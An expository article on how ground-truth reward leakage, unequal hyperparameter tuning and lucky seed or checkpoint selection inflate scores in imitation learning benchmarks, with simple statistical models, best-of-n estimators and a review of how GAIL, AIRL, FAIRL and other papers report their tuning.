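# Ground-truth reward leakage and unequal tuning in imitation learning benchmarks

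## How imitation methods are compared and where the true reward enters

Imitation learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from demonstrations of a task instead of from a reward function. Researchers mostly test imitation methods on simulated tasks that have a reward function, which they hide from the learner and use afterwards to score the result. Ground-truth leakage is any use of that hidden reward before the final measurement, for instance to pick a learning rate or to decide which saved copy of the policy to report. Unequal tuning occurs when researchers search harder for good settings for their own method than for its rivals. Either problem can raise a reported score or change which method ranks first, and readers cannot detect either from a results table alone.

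### The methods

Imitation learning is meant for tasks where a good reward is hard to write down. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk et al., 2021) gives the example of autonomous driving, where a reward is hard to design but demonstrating correct behaviour is often easy and cheap. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) sets out the strict version of the problem, in which the learner receives samples of the demonstrator's trajectories (sequences of states and actions), cannot ask for more, and gets no reward signal. According to *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi et al., 2024), the simulator may compute a reward, but the agent has no access to it, and using it to improve the policy goes against the imitation paradigm.

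Behavioural cloning (BC), the simplest method, uses supervised learning on the demonstrations to predict the demonstrator's action from a recorded state. It needs no simulator during training. Its known weakness is that errors compound, because a small mistake takes the policy to a state that the recordings do not cover, where its next prediction is likely to be worse.

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal, then trains a policy by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximise that reward. Many different reward functions can explain the same demonstrations. The older algorithms also need a lot of compute because they run reinforcement learning repeatedly.

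Adversarial imitation replaces the explicit search for a reward with a classifier. In each round of GAIL, introduced by Ho and Ermon, the current policy acts in the simulator, the classifier trains to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's, and the policy then takes a reinforcement learning step with the classifier's output as its reward. This reward is higher when the policy's behaviour looks like the demonstrator's. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) presents AIRL, which gives the classifier a special form from which one can extract a reusable reward function. Both methods train two networks against each other, which leaves many settings to choose by hand. Orsini and colleagues varied 57 settings in their first experiment on adversarial methods.

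### A standard benchmark comparison

The usual test beds are simulated robots. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner, and Hopper is a one-legged robot that must hop forward without falling. The Adroit tasks use a five-fingered hand that turns a pen to a target angle, opens a door or hammers a nail. Each task comes with a hand-written reward function.

To compare imitation methods, researchers first train an agent on the true reward by ordinary reinforcement learning until it performs well, then record a few of its episodes as demonstrations. For Adroit, they often use existing recordings instead, some from a trained agent and some from a person. Orsini and colleagues used 11 trajectories per task and kept only every twentieth state-action pair to make the problem harder. Each imitation method trains on the same recordings with the reward hidden. Fu and colleagues explain that this simulates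 a task where one would like to avoid designing a reward by hand. Finally, the researchers run each policy for a number of episodes, often 50, and average its environment return, the sum of true rewards over an episode.

Returns on different robots have different scales, so most papers rescale them:

normalised score = (R_policy − R_random) / (R_demonstrator − R_random)

A policy that acts at random scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1. On Ant, a four-legged robot, Fu and colleagues report mean returns over five runs of 1358.7 for GAIL and 1238.6 for AIRL, against 1537.9 for the demonstrator and −108.1 for a random policy. The formula converts these returns to scores of 0.89 for GAIL and 0.82 for AIRL. Fu and colleagues regarded the difference between the two methods as negligible across their tasks. They also remarked that such benchmarks are in a sense "testing on the training set", because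 the learner faces the same environment at the end as during training. Since there is no separate test environment, a return consulted while tuning a method is the same quantity that the paper later reports.

The protocol is still in use. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) scores its methods by average episodic reward and a normalised performance figure. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) apply the formula above across 114 datasets to imitation methods and methods that learn from recorded rewards.

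Whether a gap such as 0.89 against 0.82 is meaningful depends on how researchers obtained each number. These terms help describe that process. Hyperparameters are the values researchers fix before training, such as the learning rate or network size, and a configuration is one complete set of them. A seed is a number that fixes the randomness of a training run, so the same configuration gives different results under different seeds. A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved during training, and early stopping means reporting a checkpoint other than the last.

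The tuning budget is how many configurations, or how much compute, a method gets before its best result is reported. Budgets vary widely. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, allowed each method 20 evaluations, while Omi and colleagues ran about 200 configurations per method and dataset. A summary statistic can also imply a budget. Orsini and colleagues report the 95th percentile of scores over randomly drawn configurations, which they point out corresponds to a budget of roughly 13. The chance that 13 random draws all fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95^13, or about one half.

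### Where environment return can enter

The learner never receives the reward, but the experimenters see it and make many choices before the final measurement. Environment return can enter the experiment at five points.

- Choice of hyperparameters: Arulkumaran and Lillrank searched for configurations automatically, with the average return over the last five evaluations as the quantity to maximise.
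- Early stopping: *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching* (2022) includes one set of results in which the true reward decides when to stop, beside another set that relies on signals available without it.
- Choice of seeds: a team might train ten seeds and average only the five with the highest return.
- Choice among method variants during development: Ho and Ermon added a term that encourages randomness in the policy on one task, the Reacher arm, where it slightly improved performance, and left it out everywhere else.
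- The environment's rule for ending episodes: Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls, so a policy that collects any fixed positive reward per step learns to stay upright, and Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, reached about a third of the demonstrator's score this way with an untrained classifier.

Episode endings are unusual in that they reveal part of the true reward even when nobody looks at a return, because the simulator's stopping rule encodes some of the same information as the reward function.

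A single procedure can use the true reward in several of these ways. In *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024), the search scored each configuration by its highest average reward among ten evaluations spread over training, so both the configuration and the checkpoint were selected by return. Researchers can also remove one use of the reward and keep another. Omi and colleagues always evaluate the final checkpoint, which rules out early stopping on return, but they still choose configurations by the normalised score.

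Choices among variants are the hardest to trace. Orsini and colleagues made such choices in order to study them, and documented each step. They trained more than 120,000 agents with randomly drawn design choices, scored them by environment return, dropped the clearly inferior options and trained more than 250,000 further agents with the remaining ones. A laboratory that spends a year on a new method makes similar choices informally, and they don't appear in any figure for the tuning budget. The baseline's design is usually already fixed before the comparison.

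### Three different faults

Complaints about benchmark results tend to conflate three problems: using information that the setting forbids, tuning one method more than another, and reporting lucky runs. These problems have different causes, and any one of them alone can distort a comparison.

Arulkumaran and Lillrank gave every method the same tuning budget of 20 evaluations and averaged the results in the final table over five seeds. However, they tuned each method to maximise environment return, so the true reward still entered the comparison. A user with only demonstrations could not have tuned this way.

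In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is part of the problem, so tuning on it is allowed, but unequal tuning is still common. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if one algorithm gets a large tuning budget and another only its default parameters, the comparison measures tuning effort as much as algorithm quality. It recommends giving every method a comparable opportunity to perform well, which need not mean identical hyperparameters. An imitation paper could make the same mistake without using the reward if it tried a hundred configurations of its own method, picked the best by prediction error on held-out demonstrations, and ran BC on its defaults. In one of its experiments, *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) instead tuned the learning rate on a competitor and used it for all methods.

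Reporting lucky runs can inflate scores even without reward leakage or unequal tuning. Suppose a team trains each method with ten seeds, keeps the run whose visited states are closest to the demonstrator's, and reports only that run's return. This selection doesn't use the true reward and treats all methods the same, but a reader who trains one of the methods once should still expect a lower score than the published one.

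These faults also need different remedies. Rerunning the chosen configuration on fresh seeds and reporting all of them removes the luck, and equal tuning budgets deal with most of the unequal search. Neither fixes leakage, because a user without a reward could not have found the configuration by looking at the return. In practice the faults make one another worse, because the more configurations a team scores on a noisy return, the more luck the best score is likely to contain.

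### Is tuning on return legitimate?

In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) made the central argument against tuning on return. If the reward function were available, one could train a policy on it directly, and there would be no need for imitation. A benchmark that tunes on return therefore tests imitation methods in a setting where they aren't needed. They propose selecting hyperparameters under the conditions in which people will use the algorithm. Researchers may run policies in the simulator and compare their behaviour with the demonstrations, but may not look at the reward. This comparison yields a proxy metric, a score computed without environment return.

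The usual defence of tuning on return is that the return is used only to measure performance. Arulkumaran and Lillrank describe their algorithms as "evaluated (but not trained)" against the true reward. The strongest form of the defence is that a benchmark should show which algorithm rests on the better idea, and a badly chosen learning rate can hide a good one. On this view, tuning every method on return removes that problem and shows what each could do at its best. Omi and colleagues similarly state their goal as comparing algorithms after adequate tuning.

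The defence holds for the policy's weights, which the true reward never updates, but not for the procedure as a whole. A search that tries 20 configurations and keeps the one with the highest return optimises return by adjusting hyperparameters, whereas reinforcement learning does so by adjusting weights.

But the argument that one could train on the reward directly is also slightly overstated. Tuning needs only a small number of policy evaluations, while reinforcement learning needs a reward signal throughout training. Hussenot and colleagues ran each of their simulator-trained agents for a million steps, and someone who can watch 20 finished policies and say which works best may be unable to supply rewards for a million steps. Hussenot and colleagues accept that a human rater can sometimes provide a success signal, and they confine their claim to tasks where such a signal is missing, costs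 too much or could bias the resulting policy.

Much of the disagreement therefore comes down to how hard it is to measure a policy's success. Real robots are an intermediate case. Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) note in *RACE* that measuring success takes repeated physical trials for every candidate checkpoint, so the information is hard to get but not unobtainable. The obvious substitute that needs no trials, prediction error on held-out demonstrations, can fail badly. On eight simulated manipulation tasks, they ranked 12 checkpoints per run by squared prediction error, and this ranking had a mean correlation of −0.22 with the ranking by actual success (95% interval −0.62 to 0.20). A user who relied on it might as well have picked at random. Benchmark authors who tune on return avoid this difficulty.

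The two positions support different conclusions. A score tuned on return shows that some configuration in the searched range lets the method reach this level on this task. If all methods had the same tuning budget and the best configurations were rerun on fresh seeds, the table also ranks the methods by the best performance they can reach under that budget. The score does not show that someone with demonstrations but no reward can reach the same level, because that person may never find the configuration. Hussenot and colleagues found that the resulting overestimate was large on the Adroit tasks.

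If selection doesn't use the true return, the resulting score is evidence of how well the method and its selection rule work together for someone who has only the demonstrations and a simulator. It doesn't show that the method can't do better, because a low score may result from the proxy metric used for selection. A proxy can also favour a method that happens to optimise it, as prediction error favours BC.

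Method A can beat method B when both are tuned on return and lose to it when neither is. Both results are correct, because A can reach higher performance with tuning on return, while B is the better choice for someone without a reward. Imitation papers generally motivate their methods by the absence of a reward, but tuning on return only shows how well a method can perform when a reward is available to tune it.

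## How selecting the best run raises a reported score

When a team tries many configurations and reports the best one, the reported score depends on how many it tried, how noisy the scores were, and what it used to choose the best. A simple statistical model shows how large these effects can be. A configuration's true score is its average over all possible seeds. Suppose the true scores in a method's search range are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A random search draws n configurations independently from this range and keeps the best.

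The model also needs m(n), the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and spread 1. The maximum lies below x only if every draw does, which happens with probability Φ(x)^n, where Φ(x) is the probability for a single draw. Averaging over that distribution gives these values:

| n | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m(n) | 0 | 1.163 | 1.539 | 1.965 | 2.249 | 2.508 |

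The first few trials matter most. Going from 1 trial to 5 adds slightly more than going from 5 to 50.

The model is only an illustration. Real score distributions are skewed and have an upper limit, so the numbers below indicate how big the effect can get and are not predictions for any particular method.

### Unequal budgets

If the team can measure true scores without noise, the score it should expect to report is

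expected best = μ + σ·m(n)

Suppose two identical methods both have μ = 0.70 and σ = 0.10 in normalised score. If a team tries 5 configurations of one and 50 of the other, and reports the best score for each, the expected reported scores are 0.816 and 0.925. The difference of 0.109 comes entirely from the unequal search, and is larger than the gap of 0.07 between GAIL and AIRL on the Ant robot.

Both numbers are accurate, and the configuration that scored 0.925 would perform at that level again on new seeds. But the two numbers don't show that the second method is better.

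Because σ multiplies m(n), a method whose performance hardly depends on its settings gains little from extra trials. The ranking of two methods can therefore reverse as the budget grows, even when both get the same budget. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a convolutional neural network on a text classification task. Logistic regression had the higher expected best score for budgets below about 10 trials and the neural network did for larger ones, so a claim that either is better means little unless it states the budget.

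They also used the calculation in reverse to estimate how much search other papers' published scores would have required. By this estimate, one result took about 18 days of GPU time, which the original paper had not reported. In another paper, the baselines' scores implied that their search budget was too small.

Methods given the same number of trials can still be unequally well tuned. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained language models of different sizes with randomly drawn configurations. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, while at 134 million parameters 28.1% did. Five random trials would therefore have about a 34% chance of including such a configuration for the small model and an 81% chance for the large one. A 95% chance would require 37 trials for the small model and 10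 for the large one.

The regular relationship between model size and loss that other researchers had described was clear with 256 configurations per model size but invisible with 4. The experiment used language models rather than imitation learners, but the same problem arises whenever good settings are rarer for one method than for another.

### Lucky seeds

Now suppose that the team trains each configuration once, so that every observed score is the true score plus seed noise of spread τ. The observed scores have spread √(σ² + τ²), and the winner's expected reported score is μ + m(n)·√(σ² + τ²). On average, only a fraction σ²/(σ² + τ²) of its lead over the mean reflects a better configuration. The rest is luck:

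selection bias = m(n)·τ²/√(σ² + τ²)

With μ = 0.70, σ = τ = 0.10 and n = 25, the team reports 0.978 for a configuration whose true score is 0.839, which is the score a reader should expect when training it again.

In the extreme case, every configuration is equally good and the whole gain is luck. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of 100 identical configurations, where adding more keeps raising the best observed score even though the algorithm stays the same. In the model, the best score out of 100 exceeds the true score by about 2.5τ.

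*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) measures this effect in a published tuning procedure. SUNRISE, a reinforcement learning algorithm, was tuned by choosing the best of eight configurations separately for each game, with three runs per configuration. The paper applies the same procedure to SUNRISE's baseline, but with a dummy hyperparameter that has no effect on the algorithm, so any improvement comes from selection bias. Under the normal model, the procedure adds about 0.82τ to a score.

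Training each configuration on several seeds and averaging the results reduces the bias, because the noise in an average over k seeds has spread τ/√k. In the example with 25 configurations, the bias falls from 0.139 with one seed to 0.036 with five and 0.004 with fifty.

*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found this pattern in measurements of DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on a group of small control tasks. It used 250 runs of every setting to establish which settings are truly best. The bias in the winner's score approaches zero when there are many seeds. With ten or fewer seeds, which is common in published work, choosing settings separately for each task gives a bias several times larger than choosing one setting for all tasks, probably because a shared setting's score averages the noise over many tasks.

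At the other extreme, selection did no visible harm in *An Empirical Comparison of Off-policy Prediction Learning Algorithms on the Collision Task* (2021), which chose settings using 50 runs each and then ran the best ones another 50 times. The paper plots both sets of runs for one algorithm, and their error levels did not differ significantly. The model also predicts almost no bias with that many seeds.

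#### What fresh seeds can fix

Fresh seeds remove the selection bias but not the effect of unequal budgets. Suppose two identical methods again get 5 and 50 trials, now with σ = τ = 0.10 and one seed per trial:

| Trials | Reported from the search | Expected on fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.864 | 0.782 |
| 50 | 1.018 | 0.859 |

Half of the original gap survives, because the longer search really did find a better configuration.

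Noise can also make the search pick the wrong configuration, which fresh seeds can't fix. With 25 trials, a search without noise would find a configuration with an expected true score of 0.897, but the noisy search finds one at 0.839. Fresh seeds therefore give an unbiased score for the chosen configuration but underestimate the best the method could do. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* adds that a hundred fresh runs produce a narrow confidence interval around the chosen configuration's score, which readers may mistake for certainty about the method's best score. It proposes repeating the whole procedure, including the search, on new seeds many times and reporting the average and spread. This takes a lot of compute, and searching once and then running the chosen configuration on fresh seeds is still much better than reporting the winning score from the search.

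#### Dropping bad seeds

A team can introduce a similar bias without searching over configurations. If it trains one configuration on ten seeds and averages only the best five, those five runs are expected to score 1.54, 1.00, 0.66, 0.38 and 0.12 noise spreads (τ) above the true score, which raises the reported average by about 0.74τ. With τ = 0.10, a method with a true score of 0.80 would appear to score about 0.87.

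*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* rejects the argument that reporting the maximum is justified because a user could also train a method several times and keep the best run. N training runs produce only one sample of the performance of "train N times and keep the best", so measuring it properly requires repeating the whole procedure. A user without a reward could not identify the best run anyway.

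Reporting the best checkpoint raises a score in much the same way. The CURL paper, which introduced another reinforcement learning method, reported the highest score from ten evaluations during training, so luck in the evaluations and normal fluctuations in training both raised the result. The gain is usually smaller than from choosing the best of ten independent runs, because neighbouring checkpoints tend to be similar.

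### Selecting by return instead of a proxy

Leakage can change a ranking even when the budgets are equal and there is no seed noise. Suppose a team picks its configuration by a proxy metric, and let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and the true score across the configurations in the search range. If the two are jointly normal, a configuration whose proxy value is z spreads above average has an expected true score of μ + ρ·σ·z. The winner on the proxy is m(n) spreads above average in expectation, so

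expected true score = μ + ρ·σ·m(n)

The proxy is as good as the noiseless return when ρ = 1 and no better than picking at random when ρ = 0. A negative correlation is worse than random, which is a real possibility given that Kim and colleagues measured an average correlation of −0.22 for prediction error on manipulation tasks.

In a hypothetical comparison, two methods get 25 trials each. Method A is sensitive to its settings and has a poor proxy, while method B is stable and has a good proxy.

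| Method | μ | σ | ρ | Selected by return | Selected by proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.848 | 0.829 |

A scores 0.145 higher than the other method if the team looks at the return, and 0.111 lower if it doesn't. The four scores behind these differences are true scores, so using fresh seeds would not remove the reversal.

A method gains (1 − ρ)·σ·m(n) from leakage, which is 0.275 for A and 0.020 for B. Sensitive methods gain most because their good and bad configurations score very differently, and selecting by return identifies the good ones. Most configurations of a stable method score about the same, so a bad choice lowers its score only slightly.

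A poor proxy for A makes the reversal larger, but the reversal can also occur when both methods' proxies have the same correlation ρ. In that case, A comes out ahead only when ρ exceeds about 0.51. At ρ = 0.3, B scores 0.779 and A scores 0.718.

The tuning budget also affects the comparison. When the team selects by return, B is still ahead after three trials, and A overtakes it on the fourth. When the team selects by the proxies in the table, A would not catch up under any feasible budget. A user without access to the return gets less than a third of the benefit of a longer search, though a researcher who sees A improve steadily with more tuning may reasonably expect the user to get all of it.

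Adversarial imitation methods have more settings than BC, so they are plausibly more sensitive to how those settings are chosen. If they are, tuning every method on return favours them over BC. We can't tell from the model whether this happens on real benchmarks, which is an empirical question.

### Where real scores differ from the model

A normal distribution has no maximum, so in the model a longer search always promises a higher score. Real methods have a ceiling. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, derived a more realistic shape for the upper end of the distribution. Near the best settings, performance falls away roughly as a quadratic function of the distance from them. Written for a score where higher is better, and ignoring seed noise, the chance that a random configuration beats a score y is

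P(score > y) = ((β − y)/(β − α))^(γ/2)

Here β is the best achievable score, α sets how spread out the scores are, and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning the number of independent directions in which changing the settings affects performance. The expected gap between the best score found and β shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−2/γ). Ten times as many trials reduce this gap to a tenth of its size when γ is 2, but only to a little under half when γ is 6.

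The researchers tested this with 1,024 configurations each of a small language model, a fine-tuned text classifier and an image classifier. With normal seed noise added, the formula closely fitted the best 34% to 57% of scores. They also retrained eight image-classifier configurations 128 times each, ranging from the worst to the best. Seed noise was close to normal for all but the worst configuration, and its spread was nearly constant among the better ones.

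The normal model therefore describes seed noise reasonably well near the top, at least for supervised learning, but it overstates the gain from large budgets. Two teams that have both nearly reached the ceiling will differ by less than m(n) suggests. Noise in robot tasks may fit the model less well, for instance when some seeds produce a policy that walks and others produce one that falls over. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* cautions that even 30 runs can be too few when the distribution is heavily skewed.

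Omi and colleagues' data on imitation methods show roughly how σ compares with τ. Across 731 pairs of algorithm and dataset, some of them using reinforcement learning methods, scores varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92% of pairs, or 83% with outlying configurations removed. Among the top 25% of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about equal. The example with σ = τ is therefore too pessimistic for a whole search range but fairly realistic for the good configurations from which the winner usually comes, so which of these scores highest is largely luck.

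They also found that on continuous-control tasks, such as the simulated robots, most of the improvement in the best score came within 25 to 50 trials. The ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle, so a comparison may still be unreliable after the best score has leveled off.

Averaging over many good configurations makes a reported score less dependent on a single winner. Omi and colleagues averaged the top quarter of each search and compared the resulting ranking with one from independently seeded runs. The rank correlation was 0.94 on one summary measure and 0.83 on another. In the normal model, the average of the top quarter approaches μ + 1.27σ as the search grows, whereas the maximum keeps rising. The top-quarter average still favors methods that are sensitive to their configuration, and calculating it still requires the return to select the top quarter.

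### Estimating best-of-n from a finished search

A team that has finished a random search and kept all the scores can estimate the best score a shorter search would have found, without assuming that scores are normally distributed. Dodge and colleagues proposed this in *Show Your Work*, where they plot the expected best score against the number of trials.

Suppose the search produced B scores, sorted from lowest to highest as v(1) to v(B). Because random search draws each configuration independently, the probability that the best of n trials is at most v equals the probability that one trial is at most v, raised to the power n. The team doesn't know that single-trial probability, but it can use the fraction of its own B scores that are at most v. The best of n then equals v(i) with probability (i/B)^n − ((i−1)/B)^n, and the estimate is

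V(n) = Σ v(i)·[(i/B)^n − ((i−1)/B)^n], summed over i = 1 to B

For example, with scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the weights for the expected best of two are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, so the estimate is 0.69. The team gets the whole curve without training more policies.

The curve assumes independent trials, so it does not apply to searches that use earlier results to choose the next configuration, as most manual tuning does. It also stops at B trials, because Dodge and colleagues make no claim about what a longer search would find.

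#### Bias and uncertainty

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that V(n) is too low on average for any n above 1, unless all the scores are the same. The formula in effect draws n scores from the B results with replacement, so it can draw the same result twice, which wastes a trial. Their alternative averages the maximum over every possible group of n different results:

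U(n) = Σ v(i)·C(i−1, n−1)/C(B, n), summed over i = n to B

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The weights for the four scores above become 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, and the estimate rises to 0.73.

The bias can reverse a comparison. In a simulation based on real document-classification results, with 25 trials per model, the average V(n) curve was higher for the worse network at budgets of 20 to 25 trials.

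But an unbiased estimate can be less reliable than a biased one. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* that U(n) varies more from one search to the next. At n = B it is the highest score observed, so a single lucky trial can determine it. In their simulations, V(n) had the lowest mean squared error of three estimators. They then took 100 real trials of each of two text classifiers and repeatedly drew searches of 15 to 30 trials from them. Comparing the classifiers by U(n) favored the worse one more often than comparing them by V(n). The disagreement is mostly about large n relative to B, and with 100 trials the curves looked roughly the same.

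A larger problem is that either curve can look precise when it rests on very little data. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) drew two samples of 25 trials from the same document-classification results. In one sample, a recurrent network overtook a simpler network after 13 or 20 trials, depending on the estimator, but in the other it never did. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores and is the usual way to measure such uncertainty, can also be unreliable. Tang and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time by n = 20, even with 50 trials.

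Lourie, Cho and He therefore constructed confidence bands that contain the whole curve with the stated probability. They use the median best score instead of the mean because a few extreme scores can dominate a mean. At 80% confidence, a team needs about 6.25 trials for each point it wants to bound from above, so 50 trials are enough for only the first 8 points on the curve. The quadratic formula from the 2025 work gives bands that extend further, even beyond the number of trials run, if the formula fits.

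### RobustReward@N

In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues used best-of-n curves in a comparison that included imitation methods. They were testing ADVISOR, which mixes imitation with reinforcement learning and gives imitation less weight in states where the learner lacks information its teacher has. Their metric, RobustReward@N, is the expected validation reward of the best model from N random hyperparameter evaluations. Orsini and colleagues' 95th percentile serves a similar purpose with a single number.

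They compared 15 methods, including BC, GAIL and four variants of ADVISOR, on nine small grid and decision tasks. For each method and task they trained 50 randomly drawn configurations, estimated RobustReward@N for N up to 45 with the unbiased formula U(n), and used N = 10 in the main table. Every method was therefore compared at the same number of tuning trials, and readers who could run fewer trials could look up the reward to expect.

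Some of ADVISOR's leads are far too large for selection effects to explain. On a task where the agent must switch on a light before crossing a field of lava, the basic version of ADVISOR scored 0.80 and every method outside the ADVISOR family scored 0. It had the highest score of all 15 methods on six of the nine tasks.

The main table makes the family look more consistently strong than this, because it sorts the methods into five groups and reports only the best score in each group on each task. On the ordinary lava-crossing task, the ADVISOR group scores 0.96, but that score comes from a variant trained on demonstrations, and basic ADVISOR scores 0.18. The ADVISOR group has four variants and so four chances to score well on each task, while the pure reinforcement learning group has one. To get the group's score, a user would have to know which variant to use or run up to 40 evaluations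 to find out.

The curves are also less certain at large N. With 50 runs, the best run has a weight of N/50 in the estimate, which is 20% at N = 10 and 90% at N = 45. Weihs and colleagues shade the middle half of the bootstrap distribution around their curves, but the bootstrap is unreliable at large N for the reason Tang and colleagues gave.

RobustReward@N also does not remove the effects of luck or leakage. Each evaluation used a random seed, which Weihs and colleagues describe as an implicit hyperparameter, so the best of N reflects lucky seeds as well as good settings. Selection also used the validation reward. This is natural for ADVISOR, which already trains on the reward, but it is leakage for BC.

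The measure also depends on the search range. Weihs and colleagues drew learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, which puts almost half of the draws above 0.01. If all of those runs failed for some method, only five or six of its ten evaluations would be useful, which in the normal model would lower the method's score by roughly a third of a spread. Ten trials also covered the search range more thinly for some ADVISOR variants, which had three settings to search, than for BC, which had only its learning rate.

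Lourie, Cho and He point out that any model tunes faster if its search range is small enough, so a fair comparison also needs fair ranges. They chose their own ranges from intuition and past experience, as is usual. A team that knows which values work for its method can set a narrow range around them, and the tuning curve will not include the earlier trials that found them.

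## What imitation papers say about their own tuning

To judge how much selection has raised a published score, a reader needs to know how many configurations the team tried for each method, how it chose among them, how many training runs produced each score, and which checkpoint it reported. These details belong in the methods section or appendix, but even well-known papers omit many of them.

Ho and Ermon's GAIL and Fu and colleagues' AIRL set the pattern for adversarial imitation. In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) compared AIRL with their own variant, FAIRL, which changes the formula that turns the classifier's output into a reward. Two more recent papers use harder manipulation tasks. In *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation*, a two-armed robot fits a part with four holes onto four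 pegs. In *WireCraft*, Zhu, ElMallah and colleagues (2026) built a simulated benchmark for handling wires and cables.

| Paper | Configurations per method | How the team chose among them | Training runs per score | Checkpoint reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Ermon | Not stated, apart from three entropy weights on one task | Not stated, apart from return on that task | 7 on four tasks, apparently 1 on the other five | Fixed training length; BC stops on held-out error |
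| Fu and colleagues | A grid of unstated size | Not stated | 5 | Not stated |
| Ghasemipour and colleagues | 16 for AIRL and 16 for FAIRL, per task and dataset size; BC's search not described | "Best" configuration, measure not stated | 3 | Highest average return over 10 episodes |
| *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* | "Many" | Highest average reward among ten evaluations | 10 | Highest average reward among ten evaluations |
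| Zhu and colleagues | One listed, no search described | Not applicable | Apparently 1 | Highest success rate in the simulator |

None of the five teams gives all of these details for every method it tested. A handful of well-known or informative papers can't show how common a practice is, which would take a random sample of papers checked against the same list of questions. Nor does an omission prove misuse, because a team that doesn't mention a search may not have run one, or may have chosen its settings without looking at the return. Judging papers by what they admit also penalises candid researchers, since a stated weakness is easier to criticise than a missing detail.

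### How teams chose configurations

Ho and Ermon describe their final set-up in detail. Every method used the same policy network, and GAIL got the same amount of simulated experience as two older methods that also learn in the simulator (25 million steps on Hopper, for example). They don't say how they chose the network size or training length, or how many alternatives they tried.

The exception is the randomness term, which they used only on the Reacher arm. They report the return for three values of its weight at each dataset size. With 4 demonstrations, the average return was −67.2 without the term, −32.4 with a weight of 0.001 and −46.7 with a weight of 0.01 (closer to zero is better). With 11 demonstrations GAIL did best without the term, and with 18 it did best with the largest weight. Readers can therefore check whether choosing the weight by return mattered. With 4 demonstrations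 it didn't change the ranking, because BC's return of −11.0 was better than all three. Ho and Ermon note that BC needed less data than GAIL on this task.

Fu and colleagues state that they selected their hyperparameters by grid search, and they list many of the chosen values. They don't give the grid, the number of seeds per setting or, most seriously, the measure they used to choose between settings. AIRL's own training signal is a poor candidate, because when the classifier can't separate the policy from the demonstrator, the policy may be good or the classifier may just be weak. They may have used environment return, which was available and would have been the obvious choice, but this is a guess.

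On the standard imitation benchmarks, where the paper found AIRL and GAIL about equal, this gap does little harm because tuning can't have produced a false win for AIRL, although it could have hidden a loss. The gap matters more in the transfer experiments, which are the main evidence that AIRL's learned rewards are useful. In one of them, AIRL learns a reward from a normal four-legged robot, and a new policy then trains on that reward with two of the robot's legs disabled. If the grid search scored settings on the disabled robot, the result overstates how well the reward would transfer to an untested environment. Choosing settings this way probably doesn't explain the whole result, since AIRL's policy scored 130.3 while the two versions of the rival reward-learning method scored −44.8 and −43.4.

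Ghasemipour and colleagues give a much fuller account. They tuned two settings: the reward scale, which controls how much the learned reward counts relative to a bonus for randomness, and the weight of a penalty that stops the classifier's output from changing too sharply. For each of four robots and three dataset sizes, they tried 16 combinations with three seeds each, which comes to 576 training runs per method. The two methods got different grids:

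| Method | Reward scale | Penalty weight |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2, 4, 8, 16 |
| FAIRL | 64, 128, 196, 256 | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 |

The non-overlapping grids are easy to defend because early experiments on HalfCheetah had shown that AIRL and FAIRL work best in very different ranges. A shared grid built around AIRL's values would have handicapped FAIRL. However, the budget of 16 excludes those early experiments, and the paper doesn't report how many there were.

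Equal grids also didn't make the two methods equally easy to tune. In a separate test on the Ant robot, with one seed per setting, AIRL performed well over a larger part of its grid than FAIRL did. In the main results, FAIRL's returns were 6% to 10% higher than AIRL's on Ant and Walker when each policy took its most likely action, and the two were nearly equal on the other robots. Ghasemipour and colleagues don't claim that FAIRL is better, and they acknowledge in a footnote, more directly than most papers do, that in their experience either method can beat the other on these benchmarks with enough tuning.

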